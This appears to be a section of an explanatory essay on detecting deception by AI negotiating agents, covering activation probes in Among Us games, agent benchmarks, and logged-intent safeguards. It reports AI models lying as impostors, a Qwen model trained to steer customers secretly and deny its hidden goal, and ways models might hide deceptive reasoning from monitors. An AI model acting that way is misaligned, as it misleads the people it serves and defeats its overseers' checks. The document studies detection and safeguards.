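When the sender is a language model, its operator can look inside it. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant, the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is deceptive is

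1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested such probes on a text version of *Among Us* with five crewmates and two impostors. The players, copies of Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, received the rules but no suggestions for how to deceive. Another language model scored each step of their 400 games for lying and deception.

The researchers trained a probe on Phi-4's activations using a separate set of contrasting honest and dishonest examples, then applied it to the game. They measured its performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.984 on what players said, even when their private reasoning was excluded. On all actions, 77 per cent of which were not speech, it scored 0.948 with the reasoning and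 only 0.653 without it.

The high scores may reflect the model's role more than its lies. Crewmates almost never lied, so the "deceptive" label overlapped heavily with being an impostor. A probe could therefore do well by recognising that the model was playing an impostor, even when a particular statement was true. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for such uninteresting reasons. A harder test would compare true and false statements by the same impostor.

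Detecting deception also did not give the researchers a way to stop it. They tried to make Llama more honest by adjusting internal features associated with honesty and dishonesty. Small adjustments did not change how the impostors behaved, and large ones made them produce nonsense.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on tool-using agents under pressure. Its probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but detected only 56.8 per cent of deceptive runs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent. Cicero sent roughly 130 messages per league game, so a 2 per cent false-alarm rate per message would mean two or three false alarms per game.

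The deceptive agents in that test were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed a record of what the agents had done. The other side in a negotiation normally has no access to the sender's activations, but it could similarly run the conversation through its own model and probe that model's activations. Such a probe can detect only what can be inferred from the record.

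### Whether the examples are really deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the labelled examples they need to test deception detectors. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons why an apparent example may not be strategic deception.

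One is that the behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may have learned only that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. To find out, a researcher has to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, suppose France makes a false promise to England in Diplomacy. A researcher could tell France that England has already left its coast unguarded. If the promise was meant to get England to do this, France should have less reason to make it.

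The model may also be role-playing. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a model acts as a secret service agent guarding a facility and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but added descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When asked about similar prompts, it often guessed that they came from an AI safety researcher.

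Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They conclude that Gemini may have accepted its new identity, in which case it wasn't lying.

Games with moves make deceptive intent easier to identify than conversation alone, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. Smith and colleagues say that such a contradiction is the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. For example, an agent playing France can promise to stay out of the Channel and then order its fleet there. But games make the problem of role-play worse, because a model told that it is an impostor may treat lying as part of its instructions.

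Smith and colleagues also consider several ways around the shortage of examples, including looking for statements the model believes are false, whatever their purpose, and training models to hold known beliefs. They expect these approaches to help, but they expect it to remain difficult to establish what a model believes.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts, some of them from games of Among Us. Half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. In most of that half, the model contradicts something stated earlier in the transcript, so the researchers could label the falsehood without guessing what the model believed. They then trained larger probes that combine activations from several layers and, in some designs, from many words.

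They tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text alone, using eight versions of a Qwen model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two versions could give the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. On one such pair, with the private reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

The probe's results were less even across all eight versions. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, just over 0.8 on two and 0.63 on one. A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method's median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The simple method might fail on a model that has learned to hide its lies more thoroughly, but these results don't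 show that the probe would do better.

The most relevant version for negotiation secretly steered customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials to those customers, with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials. The model behaved normally with free users, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not have "believed" it had a hidden goal in that setting. An auditor who posed as a free user could therefore miss the problem.

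These probes are meant to catch only false statements, not misleading remarks that aren't false, such as Cicero's question about Italy when England asks whether their deal still holds. *AgentDecept* also included concealment and vagueness, and its combined detector caught 35.9 per cent of deceptive runs at the 2 per cent setting.

### Safeguards inside the agent

The agent's designers can also reduce the need for detection. The table compares four safeguards using the earlier example, in which France's fleet surprises England in the Channel.

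| Safeguard | If France lied | If France dropped a sincere promise | If France left out its attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak only from the planned move | Blocks the lie if it works | No effect | No effect |
| Warn when a plan changes | No effect | England can react, if there is time | No effect |
| Log the intent behind each message | Evidence afterwards | Evidence afterwards | Evidence afterwards |
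| Disclose that France is a program | England may be more cautious | England may be more cautious | England may be more cautious |

Cicero used the first of these, with filters to catch messages that contradicted its plan. A warning would help when the plan changes after a message is sent. France could tell England that it can no longer promise to stay out of the Channel, without saying what it will do instead.

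Such a rule would also affect France's choice of move. Suppose keeping the promise is worth 0.15 to France, attacking by surprise is worth 0.20, and attacking after a warning is worth 0.12. Without the rule, France attacks by surprise. If it has to warn England first, and its planner takes this into account, keeping the promise is the better choice.

A warning a few seconds before the deadline would not help England, so the rule would need a cut-off after which France could no longer drop a promise. France would also have to notice which of its earlier messages no longer matched its plan. Cicero's designers could have rerun their plan check on old messages whenever the plan changed, but that check was unreliable, so some outdated promises would have gone uncorrected.

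Disclosure means telling people that the agent is an AI. The website where Cicero played tells users that the site takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players. But Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell Cicero's opponents which games included it, because they wanted to see whether it could pass as a human and expected people to treat it differently if they knew. Afterwards they told all the participants about Cicero, gave them ways to get in touch, and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

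The concern about fair testing was reasonable, because players in later games who knew that a program was playing were more suspicious of Cicero than of each other. But telling people afterwards doesn't let them decide whether to negotiate with a program or how far to trust it. A research team could ask players in advance to accept that any of their games might include an AI, which would preserve most of the blind test. Outside research, there is no blind test to preserve, and Bakhtin and colleagues mention laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings as one guard against misuse.

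### What a logged intent proves

A log of Cicero's intents is good evidence of why it made a move, because Cicero's plan causes the move, but a language model may choose its move for reasons it never wrote down.

Smith and colleagues warned in 2025 that future models might deceive without showing it in their written reasoning. A model might become able to plan more before it writes anything, hide its reasoning in a code, or reason in a form other than language. At the time, models were much less capable when they could not write out their reasoning. By October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that models were becoming more capable without it. They also cited several cases in which developers had accidentally rewarded or penalized models during training for what their written reasoning contained, which might teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

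A logged intent is more useful for exposing a lie than for proving honesty. If France writes "attack the Channel" in its private plan and then promises England to stay out, investigators have strong evidence against it, although they still have to rule out a mistake. If France writes "Mid-Atlantic" instead, it may have been sincere, or it may have left its real plan unwritten. Researchers who use the written reasoning to label examples as honest or deceptive will likewise count all unwritten deception as honest.

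A harness could make the log more reliable by submitting the orders in the latest entry and requiring a new timestamped entry for every change. Like Cicero's log, it would then show what France would have done if the turn had ended at any moment.

France could still log a harmless move while making its promise and replace it with an attack just before the deadline. In a single game, this would look like a sincere change of mind. Over many games, investigators could check whether such changes usually followed a new offer or new information. If France kept switching without either, that explanation would be less convincing. Somebody other than the agent's operator should hold the log, because the operator may have an interest in altering it.

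### From games to bargaining for real users

None of these studies follows an agent that bargains for a real customer, so they can't show how often such agents mislead the other side. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite recent incidents in which autonomous agents tried to mislead people outside games, but those were not negotiations. The Bird Labs model comes closer to commerce, but researchers trained it to hide its goal.

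The problem of dropped promises should carry over, because it comes from the way the agent plans. Suppose a buyer's agent tells one seller that it will take a used car for £5,000, then finds a cheaper one. If it replans after every message and gives little weight to what it has said, it will break the first agreement just as Cicero would. The first seller may already have turned away another buyer.

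If lies are rarer in ordinary trade than in Diplomacy, a detector with the same error rates will be wrong in a larger share of its accusations. Its results will also be harder to check, because Diplomacy players see every order at the end of the turn, while a buyer may never learn whether the seller had another offer.

CTRL-D's method would need more work before a buyer could use it with a seller. The buyer can often estimate the bait (what it gains if the seller delivers) and the switch (what it loses if the seller doesn't), but the edge depends on the seller's costs and alternatives, which the buyer usually doesn't know. The edge is easier to estimate in Diplomacy, where a single value function trained on a very large number of games can estimate both sides' scores from a map everyone can see.

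The rates of lying in these games do not carry over to other negotiations. Diplomacy players have agreed to a game in which anyone may bluff, and an impostor in Among Us can hardly win without deceiving people. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say their games measure how well a model can deceive, not how willing it is to deceive in other situations. A model that lies constantly as an impostor might negotiate honestly for a customer, while selling something might give a model a reason to lie that it never had in a game.

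Standards of acceptable behaviour also differ between games and real negotiations. A Diplomacy player has no duty to reveal a planned attack, and its victim loses only a game. A seller's agent that avoids a question about a car's faulty brakes could endanger the buyer, even if everything it says is true. Cicero's practice of changing the subject would be a poor model for that agent. Few people, though, would expect a buyer's agent to reveal the highest price it can pay.

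A real agent also acts for a user, whom it might mislead. Cicero wasn't acting for anyone, so its games provide no evidence about whether an agent would honestly report a bad deal to the person it represents. In the Bird Labs test, the model deceived the customer it was supposed to be advising.

People who negotiate with an AI agent might want an agent of their own to check what they are told. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's results from early 2025 suggest caution about relying on one. In 2,054 games with 18 models, those trained to reason were much better impostors than the others but no better at catching impostors. This may have changed, since OpenAI's lead in the 2026 Clocktower games came from playing on the good team. But in both sets of games every player knows that somebody is lying, while a customer's agent would have to notice deception without that warning.
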